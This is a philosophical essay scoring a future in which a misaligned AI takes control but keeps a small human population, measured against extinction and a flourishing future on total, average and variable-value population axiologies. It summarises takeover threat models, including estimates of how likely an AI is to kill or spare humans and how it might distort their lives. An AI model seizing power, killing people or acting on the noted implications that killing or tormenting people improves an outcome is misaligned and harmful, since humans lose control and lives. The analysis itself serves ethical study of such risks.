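# How average, variable-value and critical-level views rank a small human population kept by an AI

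## The outcomes compared and the scale for scoring them

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people live. Its usual examples are schematic, such as whether a world of ten billion very happy people is better than a much larger and poorer one. In a more concrete case, a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, takes control of the future but keeps a small human population alive and well off. This looks much better than extinction because humanity survives, but much worse than a future in which people stayed in charge, since humanity loses almost everything it could have gone on to do.

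How close the small surviving population lies to either end of the scale depends on what makes one outcome better than another. On the best-known view, more total welfare is better, so this population is worth almost nothing compared with the future it replaced. The main rival views give less weight to numbers, so one might expect them to rank survival under an AI far above extinction. Checking this requires calculating the value of the same outcomes on the same scale for every view.

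### Extinction, custody and a flourishing future

In *extinction*, no humans live after the present generation and nothing of moral value replaces them. In *custody*, an AI holds all power and keeps a small human population alive and well off. In a *flourishing future*, humanity keeps control and a very large number of good lives follow.

It is not always clear who counts as human. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen, 2023) describes a far future with no human organisms, but with billions of minds that run on computers, descend from scanned human brains and still have psychologies much like ours. Many people would hesitate to call that extinction. The scores do not depend on whether such minds count as human, because they use only the number of lives and how good those lives are.

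Writers on long-run risk often group custody with extinction. In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) describes the prevailing approach as avoiding "roughly zero-value" futures, and gives human extinction and misaligned AI takeover as the two examples. This grouping would be harmless if takeover always killed everyone, but Ryan Greenblatt doubts that it would, and explains why in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025).

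The argument is mostly about how little an AI would give up by sparing people. An AI with effectively all power and no reason to spare anyone would probably kill everyone as a by-product of industrial expansion, for instance by boiling the oceans or taking the planet apart for material. But sparing people would take well under one billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. Most of that loss would come from delay while the AI moves people into shelters or avoids wrecking the environment around them. Greenblatt expects the delay to be under a month, and very likely under a year. Keeping people only as uploads (scanned brains running on computers) might take closer to one trillionth of those resources. So the AI would need to care only very slightly about human survival. Or it could not care at all and spare people because someone else, such as an alien civilisation that it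 meets later, would compensate it for doing so.

Greenblatt turns this into rough probabilities. He gives about 85% to the AI having at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, and about 20% to something stopping the AI from acting on it: the AI might be too impatient to accept even a short delay, several AIs might be locked in an industrial race, or the AI might never get round to such a small priority. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that a slight motivation exists and is enough. After allowing for the chance of a much stronger motivation, and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he puts extinction through industrial expansion at 15%. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people and 5% for killing during the takeover. These add up to about a 25% chance of literal extinction given takeover, meaning that the takeover leads to the death of every human within 300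 years. In expectation, about half of the people now alive die.

Greenblatt presents these guesses as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. The remaining 75% includes futures in which people survive but live badly, which do not count as custody as defined above.

Greenblatt's numbers don't imply a small population either. He estimates that about 35% of people die in the cases short of extinction, which would leave billions alive. The population might still be much smaller, because an AI motivated just enough to keep humans in existence would do little else for them. As Greenblatt points out, such an AI could destroy the biosphere and keep people in a shelter. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay from the same debate, describes a humanity with a tiny share of the matter in some four billion reachable galaxies, and argues that life within that share could still be very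 good. Farm animals suffer because people extract something useful from them, but a mature superintelligence would have no use for humans, so it would have no such reason to make their lives worse.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that even if an AI cared slightly about humans, it doesn't follow that the survivors would have good lives. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they grant for the sake of argument that an AI might have millions of small preferences, that one might be for "free people getting what they want", and that the AI might devote a billionth of the universe to it. They expect the AI's other preferences to distort this one. People who want to conserve nature would, with enough power, probably remove the larvae that eat living animals from the inside, and an AI that wanted to conserve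 humans would probably want to change them too. The AI could also interpret the preference in many ways. For example, it might digitise everyone and leave them alone in a simulated world, which would give permanent power to whoever first learned to master that world.

This is a serious reason to doubt that custody is likely, and a reason to doubt that people in custody would be well off. It doesn't settle how good custody would be if it happened. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that even with happy humans in a "terrarium", the ruin of all but a millionth or a billionth of the universe would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale. Whether they are right depends on how the value of an outcome varies with the number of people in it.

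### The total view and the Repugnant Conclusion

An *axiology* is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. It concerns what is good from no particular person's point of view, and it does not by itself settle what anyone ought to do. Mogensen says explicitly that his use of axiology does not presuppose consequentialism, the doctrine that only outcomes bear on right and wrong. Someone can consistently hold that custody is better than extinction but that it would be wrong to help bring custody about.

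The axiologies discussed here are all *impersonal views*, on which one outcome can be better than another without being better for any particular person. The people living in custody ten thousand years from now would never exist if humanity had died out, and many philosophers doubt that existing can be better for someone than never existing. Impersonal views can count these people's lives in favour of custody even if that doubt is correct. Person-affecting views, which tie an outcome's value more closely to what is good or bad for particular people, need separate treatment.

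Greaves notes in *Population axiology* that virtually all work in the field describes an outcome by how many people ever live in it and by each person's lifetime welfare. *Lifetime welfare* is how good a whole life is for the person living it, with zero for a life that is neither good nor bad for them. Because the count covers everyone who ever lives, it includes the dead as well as the living and the unborn, which makes no difference on some views and a large difference on others. The method also treats every value other than welfare as equal across the outcomes. Humanity's loss of control over its future under AI custody therefore affects the scores only so far as it makes someone's life go worse, although one might think the loss bad in itself, however pleasant the result.

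On the *total view*, one outcome is better than another if and only if its sum of welfare is greater. An outcome's value is then the number of people who ever live multiplied by their average lifetime welfare. The view is appealing because if good lives are good things, more of them should be better.

A problem arises when one of the two factors grows while the other shrinks. Take ten billion people, each with a lifetime welfare of 100. Their total is 10¹². A life with a welfare of 0.01 is barely worth living, but 10¹⁴ such lives reach the same total, and one more makes the total higher, so the larger population ranks as better. The philosopher Derek Parfit stated the general result in 1984. For any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives barely worth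 living (wording reproduced in Ryberg 2019, *Repugnant Conclusion*). Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion and refused to accept it.

Arrhenius, Ryberg and Tännsjö (2006) report in *The repugnant conclusion* that many philosophers agree with Parfit, but that it has proved surprisingly difficult to find a theory that avoids the conclusion without implying others just as hard to believe. Greaves attributes this difficulty to several theorems, which show that no axiology can satisfy every condition on certain short lists, even though each condition seems compelling by itself. Choosing an axiology then looks like choosing which intuition one is least unwilling to give up. Some philosophers keep the total view and accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Others move to the *average view*, on which only average welfare matters, or to a *variable-value view*, on which extra people add value but less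 and less as the population grows. Still others keep the sum but count only the welfare above some positive *critical level*.

The total view's low ranking of custody and the Repugnant Conclusion both come from multiplying average welfare by population size, although the Repugnant Conclusion concerns vast numbers of poor lives and custody a small number of good ones. If enough drab lives can outweigh ten billion excellent ones, then enough good lives can make the value of ten billion good ones negligible by comparison. Someone who gives up the total view because of the Repugnant Conclusion might hope to avoid its low ranking of custody too. In "No Easy Eutopia", one of the essays in *Better Futures*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill write that a small population with high welfare would miss out on almost all value on the total view, while on critical-level or variable-value views "the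 opposite could be true". This has to be checked for each view, since a theory can block the Repugnant Conclusion and still give custody a value close to that of extinction.

### The custody score

Let V be the value that a given view assigns to an outcome. The *custody score* on that view is

custody score = [V(custody) − V(extinction)] ÷ [V(flourishing) − V(extinction)]

The numerator is the value of custody minus the value of extinction, and the denominator is the value of the flourishing future minus the value of extinction. A score of 0 means that custody is as good as extinction, 1 means that it is as good as the flourishing future, and 0.5 means that it is halfway between the two. The score is negative if custody is worse than extinction, which some views allow even when everyone in custody has a good life. The scale only works if the flourishing future is better than extinction, because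 the denominator must be positive.

The 0-to-1 scale comes from Moorhouse and MacAskill, who give extinction a value of 0 and a "best feasible future" a value of 1. The latter is a future at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go. They call a future "mostly great" if it reaches at least 0.5. The top of the custody scale is instead a particular flourishing future with a stated number of lives, which may fall well short of the best humanity could do.

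Average welfare and total welfare are different kinds of quantity, and nobody can say how many points of one equal a point of the other. Dividing by the distance between extinction and flourishing removes the units, so the score on either view is a share of that distance. Multiplying all of a view's values by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to all of them, does not change the score.

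However, the score needs more than a ranking, because it depends on the distances between outcomes. Ranking outcomes by the cube of average welfare gives the same order as ranking them by average welfare, but it changes the distances and therefore the score. Moorhouse and MacAskill set the distances by comparing sure outcomes with gambles, so their scores also serve as betting odds. The scores below follow a simpler convention and use the formula in which philosophers normally write each view, such as the sum of welfare for the total view and the average for the average view.

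### The reference case

The score also needs numbers for the three outcomes. The ones in the table are round, and nobody should read them as forecasts.

| Outcome | Past and present lives | Later lives | Welfare of each later life | Total welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | 10¹¹, average welfare 1 | none | – | 10¹¹ |
| Custody | 10¹¹, average welfare 1 | 10¹⁰ | 2 | 1.2 × 10¹¹ |
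| Flourishing future | 10¹¹, average welfare 1 | 10¹⁷ | 2 | about 2 × 10¹⁷ |

The hundred billion figure is a rough count of everyone born so far. Their average welfare is the unit, so a life at welfare 2 is twice as good for the person living it as the average life up to now. Every row includes these same people. Mogensen similarly compares possible worlds that share the actual past and differ only afterwards.

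In custody, the AI keeps one million people at a time for a million years. Each person lives a hundred years, so there are ten thousand generations and 10¹⁰ lives in total. The flourishing future has 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times as many. A population of a hundred billion, the size of the "common-sense utopia" that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, would reach that total in a hundred million years if each person lived a hundred years. The total is small by the standards of this literature. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* counts four billion galaxies as reachable, which works out to about 25 million lives per galaxy over all time.

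Later lives have the same welfare in custody as in the flourishing future. This assumption is deliberately generous to custody, so that any difference between the two outcomes comes only from the number of lives.

On the total view, custody is worth 2 × 10¹⁰ more than extinction, and the flourishing future is worth 2 × 10¹⁷ more. The custody score is therefore 10⁻⁷, or one ten-millionth. The exact figure depends on the made-up populations, but the score stays low even if they change a lot. If the AI kept ten billion people at a time, more than are alive today, instead of one million, the score would rise only to one thousandth. A larger flourishing future would lower it again.

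The reference case counts only human lives, which leaves out two things that could matter a great deal. The first is any welfare of the AI itself. If AI systems can have good or bad lives, a takeover might produce enormous numbers of them, and Mogensen states that every being with moral status contributes to the value of the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale puts extinction at 0 only on the condition that nothing morally valuable succeeds humanity, and counting only human lives keeps that condition in place. The second is the size of non-human and alien populations, which also affects the scores on several views.

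The reference case also leaves out the deaths of people now alive. On Greenblatt's estimates, a takeover that stops short of extinction still kills about a third of them. Extinction by definition kills them all, and a flourishing future need not kill any. The reference case assumes that the present generation lives the same lives in all three outcomes, as if extinction came about because nobody had children, so the outcomes differ only in the value of later lives. This leaves out an advantage of custody over extinction that may be the one most people alive today care about most. Including it would make little difference to custody's score on the total view. If extinction would halve the lifetime welfare of eight billion people and custody would spare all of them that loss, custody would gain another 4 × 10⁹ units, and its score would rise from 1.0 to 1.2 ten-millionths.

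### Two senses of "far above extinction"

On the total view, custody is a very large gain over extinction. Ten billion people live, each with a life twice as good as the average so far. On the figures in the table, their combined welfare of 2 × 10¹⁰ units is a fifth of all the welfare in human history to date. Custody scores only one ten-millionth because it is measured against a flourishing future with ten million times as much welfare.

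"Custody is far above extinction" can mean that custody is better by a large absolute amount, or that it covers a large share of the distance to a flourishing future. A defender of the total view can consistently accept the first claim and deny the second. Moorhouse and MacAskill draw the same contrast when they say that many futures would be "truly wonderful, in absolute terms" and still fall far short of what humanity could have achieved. The custody score measures the share, which is what matters when dividing effort between avoiding extinction and keeping humanity in control.

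Custody can also score high while adding little value. Suppose that on some view human history up to now has a value of 100, custody would bring it to 100.9, and a flourishing future would bring it to 101. Custody then scores 0.9, and its defenders can say that it secures nine tenths of what was at stake. But its gain over extinction is less than one percent of the value already there, and the score is high mainly because, on that view, a flourishing future adds so little.

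## Average utilitarianism

Average utilitarianism, or the average view, can be written as a formula. If N people ever live, and their lifetime welfares are w₁, w₂ and so on up to w_N, the value of the outcome is

V = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) ÷ N

The total view uses the same sum without dividing by N. Because the average view divides by N, a larger population is not better in itself. If everyone has the same welfare, a thousand people are as good as a quadrillion. The average view therefore avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, since a population of lives barely worth living has a barely positive average however large it is.

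The standard version of the average view gives custody a score of 0.09. One might expect a score close to 1, since custody and the flourishing future differ only in population size in the reference case. Other versions give scores from 0.01 to 1, depending mostly on whose welfare goes into the average.

### The case for averaging

Few philosophers accept the average view. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) names three defenders: the ecologist Garrett Hardin, the economist John Harsanyi, and Michael Pressman. Hardin, writing in 1968 about population growth on a finite planet, wanted the maximum good per person and held that the best population is smaller than the largest possible one. Pressman argues for the view in *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism* (2015), though he describes a near consensus that it is absurd.

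The best-known argument for average utilitarianism is Harsanyi's. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, Harsanyi (1977) begins with someone who prefers capitalism to socialism because capitalism has made him a millionaire, which is a personal preference. If he instead had to choose between the two systems with an equal chance of ending up in any position in the society he chose, his own advantages could not sway him, and Harsanyi would count his preference as a moral judgement. In a society of n people, he would have a 1/n chance of getting each person's level of utility. By standard decision theory, he should maximise his expected utility, which is the society's average utility.

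Economists call this result Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem, according to Weymark's (2013) encyclopedia entry *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)*. Weymark also reports Amartya Sen's objection that the utilities of decision theory, which describe how people choose between gambles, are not the right kind of quantity for comparing how well off people are.

Even if Sen is wrong, it isn't clear that the argument favours the average over the total. When the number of people is fixed, the sum and the average rank outcomes in the same order. Harsanyi notes that the rankings can differ for population policy. He says in a footnote that the average then gives "incomparably superior results", but he doesn't argue for this there.

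The gap matters here because custody and the flourishing future contain very different numbers of people. Harsanyi's chooser is certain to exist, so he compares averages. But suppose he draws a ticket from a fixed pool of 10¹⁸ possible people, and a ticket for someone who never exists is worth zero. His expected welfare in every outcome is then total welfare divided by 10¹⁸, so he ranks outcomes exactly as the total view does, and custody's score falls back to one ten-millionth. The argument supports averaging only if there is a good reason to leave out people who never exist. *Against the Repugnant Conclusion*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, leaves them out because the exercise can't work with an infinite set of possible people, but it works well enough with a finite pool. A better reason may be that the chooser has to imagine himself in someone's place, which he can't do for a person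 who never exists.

*The Sum of Averages* (Grill 2023) gives a simpler motivation. If we learn that a population's total welfare is enormous, we still don't know whether its members are thriving or there are just very many of them. If we learn that its average welfare is high, we know how the population is doing. Grill writes that we hope people born in 2100 will have good lives but don't hope that there will be many of them.

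### Custody on the standard version

To score custody, we need to know how the average moves when people are added. Suppose B people live at an average welfare of z, so that their total is Bz. Adding n people at welfare w brings the total to Bz + nw and the population to B + n. Subtracting the old average from the new one gives

change in average = (Bz + nw) ÷ (B + n) − z = n(w − z) ÷ (B + n)

Adding n people with average welfare w to B others with average welfare z changes the overall average by (w − z) × n ÷ (B + n). The fraction n ÷ (B + n) is the new people's share of everyone who ever lives. Since that share can't exceed 1, the average can't change by more than the gap between w and z, however many people are added.

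In the reference case, B is 10¹¹ and z is 1, so extinction has a value of 1. Custody adds 10¹⁰ lives at welfare 2. They make up one eleventh of all human lives, so the average rises by one eleventh, to about 1.09. The flourishing future adds 10¹⁷ lives at the same level. These are nearly all human lives, so the average is within a millionth of 2. The custody score is therefore about 0.09.

This is almost a million times the score on the total view, but it is still low because the hundred billion people who have already lived pull the average down, and 10¹⁰ newcomers are too few to raise it much. If lives in custody are as good as lives in the flourishing future, and both are better than the past average, the gap w − z cancels out of the score. The score is then very nearly the kept people's share of all humans in history, whether later lives are at 2 or at 50.

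The score therefore depends heavily on how many people the AI keeps. With 10¹² kept lives instead of 10¹⁰, it rises to about 0.91. That would take a hundred million people at a time for a million years, or the original one million people for a hundred million years. The score reaches the halfway point at 10¹¹ lives. An AI that kept eight billion people at a time would reach that number in about 1,250 years if each person lived for a century. The size of the flourishing future hardly matters. If it contained 10³⁰ lives instead of 10¹⁷, custody would still score 0.09, whereas on the total view its score would fall by another factor of ten trillion.

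If extinction also halved the lifetime welfare of the eight billion people now alive and custody did not, the average under extinction would be 0.96, and custody's score would rise from 0.09 to about 0.13.

Very little is at stake on this view in absolute terms. Custody raises the average by 0.09, the same as giving each of the eight billion people now alive about 1.1 extra units of lifetime welfare and then letting humanity die out. Even the flourishing future, with 10¹⁷ lives, does no more good than an extra 12.5 units for each person alive today. In Tarsney and Thomas's example, ten billion people have welfare 1, and on the average view raising them all to 2 is better than creating any number of new people at 1.5.

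### Whose welfare goes into the average

Hurka (1982) points out in *Average Utilitarianisms* that the average view is really several theories. The total view adds up happiness across people and across times in either order with the same result, but the order matters if a theory averages at either step. The standard version adds up the happiness within each life and then averages across lives. Other versions average across the people alive at each moment, and then either add up or average the results across moments. Hurka distinguishes six such theories that cover all of human history, and mentions others that count only future people and times. Tarsney and Thomas count at least twelve versions in his work, and find the standard one the most plausible.

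These choices matter more to custody's score than almost anything else about the view. The table applies five versions to the reference case.

| How the version averages | Extinction | Custody | Flourishing future | Custody score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Across all lives in history | 1 | 1.09 | 2.00 | 0.09 |
| Across the lives of present and future people | 1 | 1.56 | 2.00 | 0.56 |
| Across the lives of future people only | undefined | 2 | 2 | 1 |
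| Across people at each moment, then across all moments in history | 1 | 1.77 | 2.00 | 0.77 |
| Within each future generation, then adds the generations up | 0 | 20,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.01 |

Leaving out the dead raises the score from 0.09 to 0.56, because the 10¹⁰ kept people then share the average with only eight billion others. Averaging over moments also helps custody, for a less obvious reason. Humanity is roughly 300,000 years old, and if every year counts equally, the long stretches of prehistory with few people in them matter as much as the crowded twentieth century. A million years of custody would be more than three quarters of human history. (The row assumes that people's welfare at an average moment has been 1 so far and would be 2 from now on.)

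Averaging over moments has a serious defect, however. Hurka imagines a world where almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year and one person enjoys 900. Killing that person raises the average at every later moment, so the theory implies that they should be killed. It also implies that an AI would improve things by regularly killing the least happy of the people it kept. The standard version does not have this implication, because a person who dies early is still counted, and losing good years lowers their lifetime welfare and therefore the average.

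The last row of the table is Grill's own proposal. It assigns each life to the period in which it starts, averages lifetime welfare within each period, and adds up the averages. Because a life stays in its birth period, killing someone with good years ahead never helps. Grill uses one-year periods, but centuries are easier to count and give the same ratio. Custody contains ten thousand generations with an average welfare of 2. If the flourishing future has a hundred billion people at a time, it lasts a hundred million years and contains a million generations with the same average. So custody scores 0.01, because it lasts a hundredth as long.

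On this version, the number of people in a generation has no effect. If the AI kept a single happy person at a time for a hundred million years, the score would be 1. Grill discusses a nearly identical case, in which one person lives alone and clones herself on her deathbed. He suggests that what seems missing may be culture and diversity rather than welfare. For those who find this unsatisfying, he adds that the first million or so births in each period could have some extra value of their own. One million people who each live a century have only about 10,000 births a year, so this change would rank custody well below a flourishing future of equal length.

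If generation averages are added up, a long enough future can also make up for low welfare, as Hurka noted of the version that adds up moments. If the AI kept a million people at a time for a billion years, at a welfare of only 0.3, the generation averages would add up to three million, against two million for the flourishing future, and custody would score 1.5. The view would rank this long and rather bleak captivity above 10¹⁷ lives at nearly seven times the welfare.

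*Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) identifies a worse problem. For example, three people might have lifetime welfares of 31, 21 and 11, with the first two born in one period and the third in the next. The period averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. If the person at 21 is instead born in the later period, and all three people are one unit worse off, the averages become 30 and 15, which add up to 45. The theory ranks this outcome higher although it is worse for everyone, and an AI that controlled when people were born could keep making such changes indefinitely. I think the objection is decisive, and so do Tarsney and colleagues, although they note that climate economists often use similar formulas.

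### A future with nobody in it

If only future people count, custody and the flourishing future both have an average of 2, but extinction has no average because it contains no future lives. Tarsney and Thomas set such empty worlds aside for this reason. To score custody, a defender of the future-only version has to stipulate a value, e, for extinction.

If custody and the flourishing future have the same average, the score is 1 for any e below it, so the exact value chosen for e makes no difference in the reference case. Zero is the obvious choice, and Grill also gives empty periods a value of zero. But this oddly makes extinction exactly as good as a future full of people whose lives are neither good nor bad for them, since that future also has a value of zero.

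Another odd consequence doesn't depend on choosing zero. One future person at welfare 2 gives the same average as 10¹⁷ such people, so the first person accounts for the entire difference between extinction and a flourishing future. The score of 1 is weak support for custody, because it would be just as high if the AI kept one contented person for one lifetime and then let humanity end.

Counting present people as well avoids the empty average and lowers the score to 0.56. But it still ignores the dead, and Tarsney and Thomas argue against that. One of their objections is that we normally think an act is worth doing because it makes the world better, and it is harder to see why improving only the future part of the world should count if the act makes the world as a whole worse. They also show that people who hold the same theory at different times can end up working against each other. In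 their example, someone first chooses between creating one person at welfare 0, who will be gone before the next decision, and one person at −1, who will live later. Someone else then chooses between adding three people at 5 and adding one person at 6. The person at 6 gives the higher average if only the new people count, but the three at 5 give the higher average if the person at −1 counts too. The earlier chooser foresees this and creates the person at −1 to get the three at 5. Both choosers would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

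### When the kept lives are less good

All these scores assume that people in custody live as well as people in a flourishing future. The average view gives full weight to quality of life, so a gap in welfare would change the scores. If welfare were 200 in the flourishing future and still 2 in custody, then with extinction set at zero, custody's score on the future-only version would drop from 1 to 0.01. The score would also depend on e, the value stipulated for extinction. It would be 0.005 if e were 1, and 0.34 if e were −100.

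On the standard version, the score would be about 0.0005. Keeping more people would raise it, but it would stay below about 0.005 however many were kept, because average welfare in custody can never rise above 2.

On the standard version, custody also ranks below extinction whenever the kept lives fall short of the past average, even if they are very good. Hurka imagines that human lives have so far averaged 100,000 units of happiness, on a scale where the best lives today contain 1,000, and that a change in the climate will reduce the average for future lives to 90,000. The theory still implies that people should stop having children and let humanity die out.

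With the same proportions, the kept lives in the reference case would have a welfare of 0.9. The average would fall from 1 to about 0.99, and custody would score −0.009. With a hundred times as many kept lives, custody would score −0.09, so the longer these people's descendants went on living good lives, the worse the outcome would be. Greaves calls such verdicts at least puzzling, because the extra people are, if anything, glad to be alive and their existence hurts nobody.

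A defender can reply that this is unlikely to happen. For most of history a large share of children died young, so the average life up to now was probably not very good, and people an AI kept in comfort would easily have better lives. That may well be true, but the ranking of custody and extinction then depends on how people lived thousands of years ago. Jeff McMahan raised this objection in 1981, and Parfit gave it its usual form, that research on the ancient Egyptians can't be relevant to whether we should have children. Such research seems no more relevant to whether an AI should keep humanity going.

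### The Sadistic Conclusion and Hell Three

The average view has a worse problem when the alternatives include miserable lives. Suppose an AI will keep either 10¹⁰ people at welfare 0.5, whose lives are good but only half as good as the past average, or 10⁸ people whom it torments, at welfare −5. Average welfare over all of history is about 0.955 with the first group and about 0.994 with the second. The average view therefore ranks the outcome with the tormented people higher, and would do so even if there were 760 million of them.

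This is an instance of the *Sadistic Conclusion*, which Greaves states as the claim that adding people with negative welfare is sometimes better than adding people with positive welfare to the same starting population. It arises because many slightly below-average lives can lower the average more than a few terrible ones.

If the AI is going to keep one of the two groups, average utilitarianism favours the wrong one, the tormented group. A defender might point out that the view ranks both groups below extinction, so it never recommends creating tormented people when creating nobody is possible, but this doesn't help when the AI will keep somebody. Counting only future people fixes the ranking here, since 0.5 is a higher average than −5. The problem returns if other people will exist in the future whichever group the AI keeps. If 10¹⁰ people at welfare 2 will live anyway, adding the larger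 group lowers the future average to 1.25, while adding the tormented group lowers it only to about 1.93.

A stronger reply is that other theories have the same problem. Greaves shows that the usual variable-value views, and critical-level views with a positive level, also lead to the Sadistic Conclusion, so someone who rejects the average view on this ground can't switch to one of those instead. Grill takes the objection more seriously and concludes that averaging is appropriate only for future lives with positive welfare. Bad lives would count against an outcome in some other way, which would rule out the preference for the tormented group. He accepts that someone still needs to work out how the parts of such a theory fit together.

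Average utilitarianism can count adding miserable people as an improvement, not just as the lesser evil, as in the Sadistic Conclusion. In Parfit's example Hell Three, most people have lives much worse than nothing, and the only exceptions are the sadistic tyrants who make them suffer. The victims cannot kill themselves. The tyrants truthfully say that if the victims have children, those children will suffer slightly less than their parents. On the average view, having the children would make things better because it would raise the average.

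Suppose an AI, in place of the tyrants, is going to keep 10⁸ future people at −10. Adding 10¹⁰ more at −9 raises the future average to about −9.01, so the future-only version ranks that outcome higher even though it has about a hundred times as many victims. The standard version doesn't, because the average over human history starts at 1 and each new victim lowers it. But this result depends on past lives having been good overall, and it might not hold if the average included wild animals. The standard version also gives the wrong reason for its ranking. Adding tormented people is bad because of what happens to them, whatever the average was before.

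### Survey evidence

Some people share the intuition behind the average view, even in cases like Hell Three. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola et al. 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In one, participants compared a population of 1,000 very happy people with a population of 1,000 equally happy people and 1,000 others who were less happy, at level 10, 50 or 90. They answered on a scale from 1 (the population with the better average is better) to 7 (the one with the better total is better). Other participants saw the same comparison with unhappy people at −10, −50 or −90. Participants tended to think it better to add suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised the average. When the researchers asked people to reflect instead of relying on intuition, their answers moved towards the total.

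Most participants did not consistently rank populations by average welfare. They preferred the population with the higher total when the averages were equal, and the one with the higher average when the totals were equal. When average and total conflicted, most people's preferences fell between the rankings that each would give.

Participants also thought that adding one happy person made a world better, both when the world was empty and when it already contained ten billion people. This isn't evidence against the average view, because the ten billion people had neutral lives, so a happy newcomer would raise the average as well as the total. The more extreme ratings for the empty world are more informative, because on the total view one extra happy life should add the same value to both worlds.

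These results are weak evidence about which theory is true. The researchers say their aim is descriptive, and most participants had probably never thought about such questions. A choice between populations of 1,000 and 2,000 is also very different from one between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁷ lives. At that larger scale, a preference that falls between the average and the total could give custody almost any value between one ten-millionth and 0.09.

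## Views on which extra people add less and less value

The survey participants whose preferences fell between the average and the total had no formula for combining the two. Variable-value views, on which each extra good life adds less value than the one before, provide such a formula. On these views, custody's score depends on how quickly the value of extra lives declines. If only future people count, custody scores 0.99 when the first hundred million lives provide half of all the value that extra lives can add, and 0.001 when it takes ten trillion lives to reach half.

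### Endangered species and Theory X

The idea and its name come from Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*. Many people think that population growth is worth more at low numbers than at high ones, even apart from its effects on people already alive, and Hurka set out principles that capture this. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, explains that Hurka draws an analogy with endangered species, where people work hard to save the last few animals simply because so few are left. At very low numbers, Hurka even wants an extra person to count for more than their own welfare, so that growth could be worth some loss in total welfare.

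The analogy can be read in more than one way, since people may want to save the species' future, or a distinct kind of life, without caring about the number of animals as such. The Saturation View develops the idea about kinds of life by discounting lives for being similar instead of for being numerous. The analogy also bears on whether to count past lives. Billions of passenger pigeons lived before the last one died in 1914, but this hardly made the last few birds less worth saving.

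In a case Sider takes from Parfit, Adam and Eve are the only people in the world, each with a lifetime welfare of 100, and they could create a hundred more people at 99. On the average view, this would make things worse, because the average would fall to about 99. Sider objects that the number of people surely has some value when the population is that low. On a variable-value view that treats a hundred people as a small population, creating the extra people would make the outcome about fifty times as good.

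In V1, the simpler of Hurka's two versions of his view, the value of a population is its average welfare multiplied by a factor that grows with its size, but more and more slowly. Grill points out two odd consequences of V1 in *Mänsklighetens undergång ur ett befolkningsaxiologiskt perspektiv* (2015), a Swedish essay on the end of humanity. Doubling average welfare is always better than doubling the population, which seems wrong when only a handful of people are left and humanity might die out. Doubling average welfare is also exactly as good as doubling how long humanity lasts. Hurka prefers V2, in which raising the average also has diminishing returns, because it avoids both consequences.

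Hurka values the population that exists at each moment and then combines the results across all moments. The averages Hurka had distinguished a year earlier include one calculated this way. Most later writers instead apply the curve of diminishing value once, to everyone who ever lives. Custody can score very differently under the two procedures.

Six years later the economist Yew-Kwang Ng reached a similar formula by a different route. Parfit had been looking for a theory, which he called "Theory X", that would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without implying anything equally bad. In *What should we do about future generations?* (1989), Ng argues that no such theory exists, because two principles that Parfit wanted to keep together imply the Repugnant Conclusion. The first, Mere Addition, is that adding people with lives worth living, without affecting anyone else, does not make an outcome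 worse. The second is that, for a fixed number of people, an equal distribution with higher total welfare is better than an unequal one with lower total welfare.

Together, the two principles imply that an enormous population of lives barely worth living can be at least as good as ten billion excellent lives. Suppose ten billion people have welfare 100, and 10¹⁵ people are added at 0.01. By Mere Addition, the result is no worse. The average is now about 0.011, so putting everyone at 0.02 raises the total and makes welfare equal, which is an improvement under the other principle.

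Ng's Theory X′ avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by giving up Mere Addition in cases where he finds it less compelling. In the usual statement of the theory, the first person has a weight of 1, the second a fixed fraction q, the third q², and so on. The theory multiplies average welfare by the sum of these weights, which is at most 1 ÷ (1 − q) however many people there are. For impartial comparisons between futures, Ng uses the total view instead of X′ and accepts the Repugnant Conclusion.

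### The shape of the curve

Hurka's V1 and Ng's X′ have the same form:

V = average welfare × g(N)

Here N is the number of people, and g is a function that rises with N, so more people at the same average are better. It is concave, so each extra person raises it by less than the last one did, and bounded, so it approaches a ceiling that it never passes. Greaves explains why such a view resembles the total view at small numbers and the average view at large ones. When N is near zero, g is almost a straight line, so V is roughly proportional to average welfare times N, which is total welfare. When N is large, g is almost flat, so only changes in the average can still change V much.

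The ceiling on g blocks the Repugnant Conclusion. If g never exceeds 1, a population at welfare 0.01 never has a value above 0.01, whatever its size, and a large enough population at welfare 100 has a higher value. According to *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2022), views of this form avoid the Repugnant Conclusion if and only if g is bounded. The paper also proves, for a much wider class of views, that any view which avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion, so no choice of g avoids both. This proof assumes a mild condition, that existing inequalities become negligible once enough equally well-off people are added.

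Tarsney and Thomas distinguish a second, more general type of variable-value view, which replaces the average with a function of it:

V = f(average welfare) × g(N)

If f is concave, extra welfare has diminishing returns as well, which is the idea behind Hurka's V2.

A convenient choice for g is N ÷ (N + k), where k is the number of people at which g reaches half its ceiling. With k = 10¹⁰, g reaches half its ceiling at ten billion people and 90% of it at ninety billion. If f is the square root, doubling the population is better than doubling its average welfare when there are fewer than about 0.7k people. Hurka wanted this result for a species in danger of dying out.

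This g also makes V1 easy to interpret. Average welfare is total welfare divided by N, so N cancels and leaves

V = total welfare ÷ (N + k)

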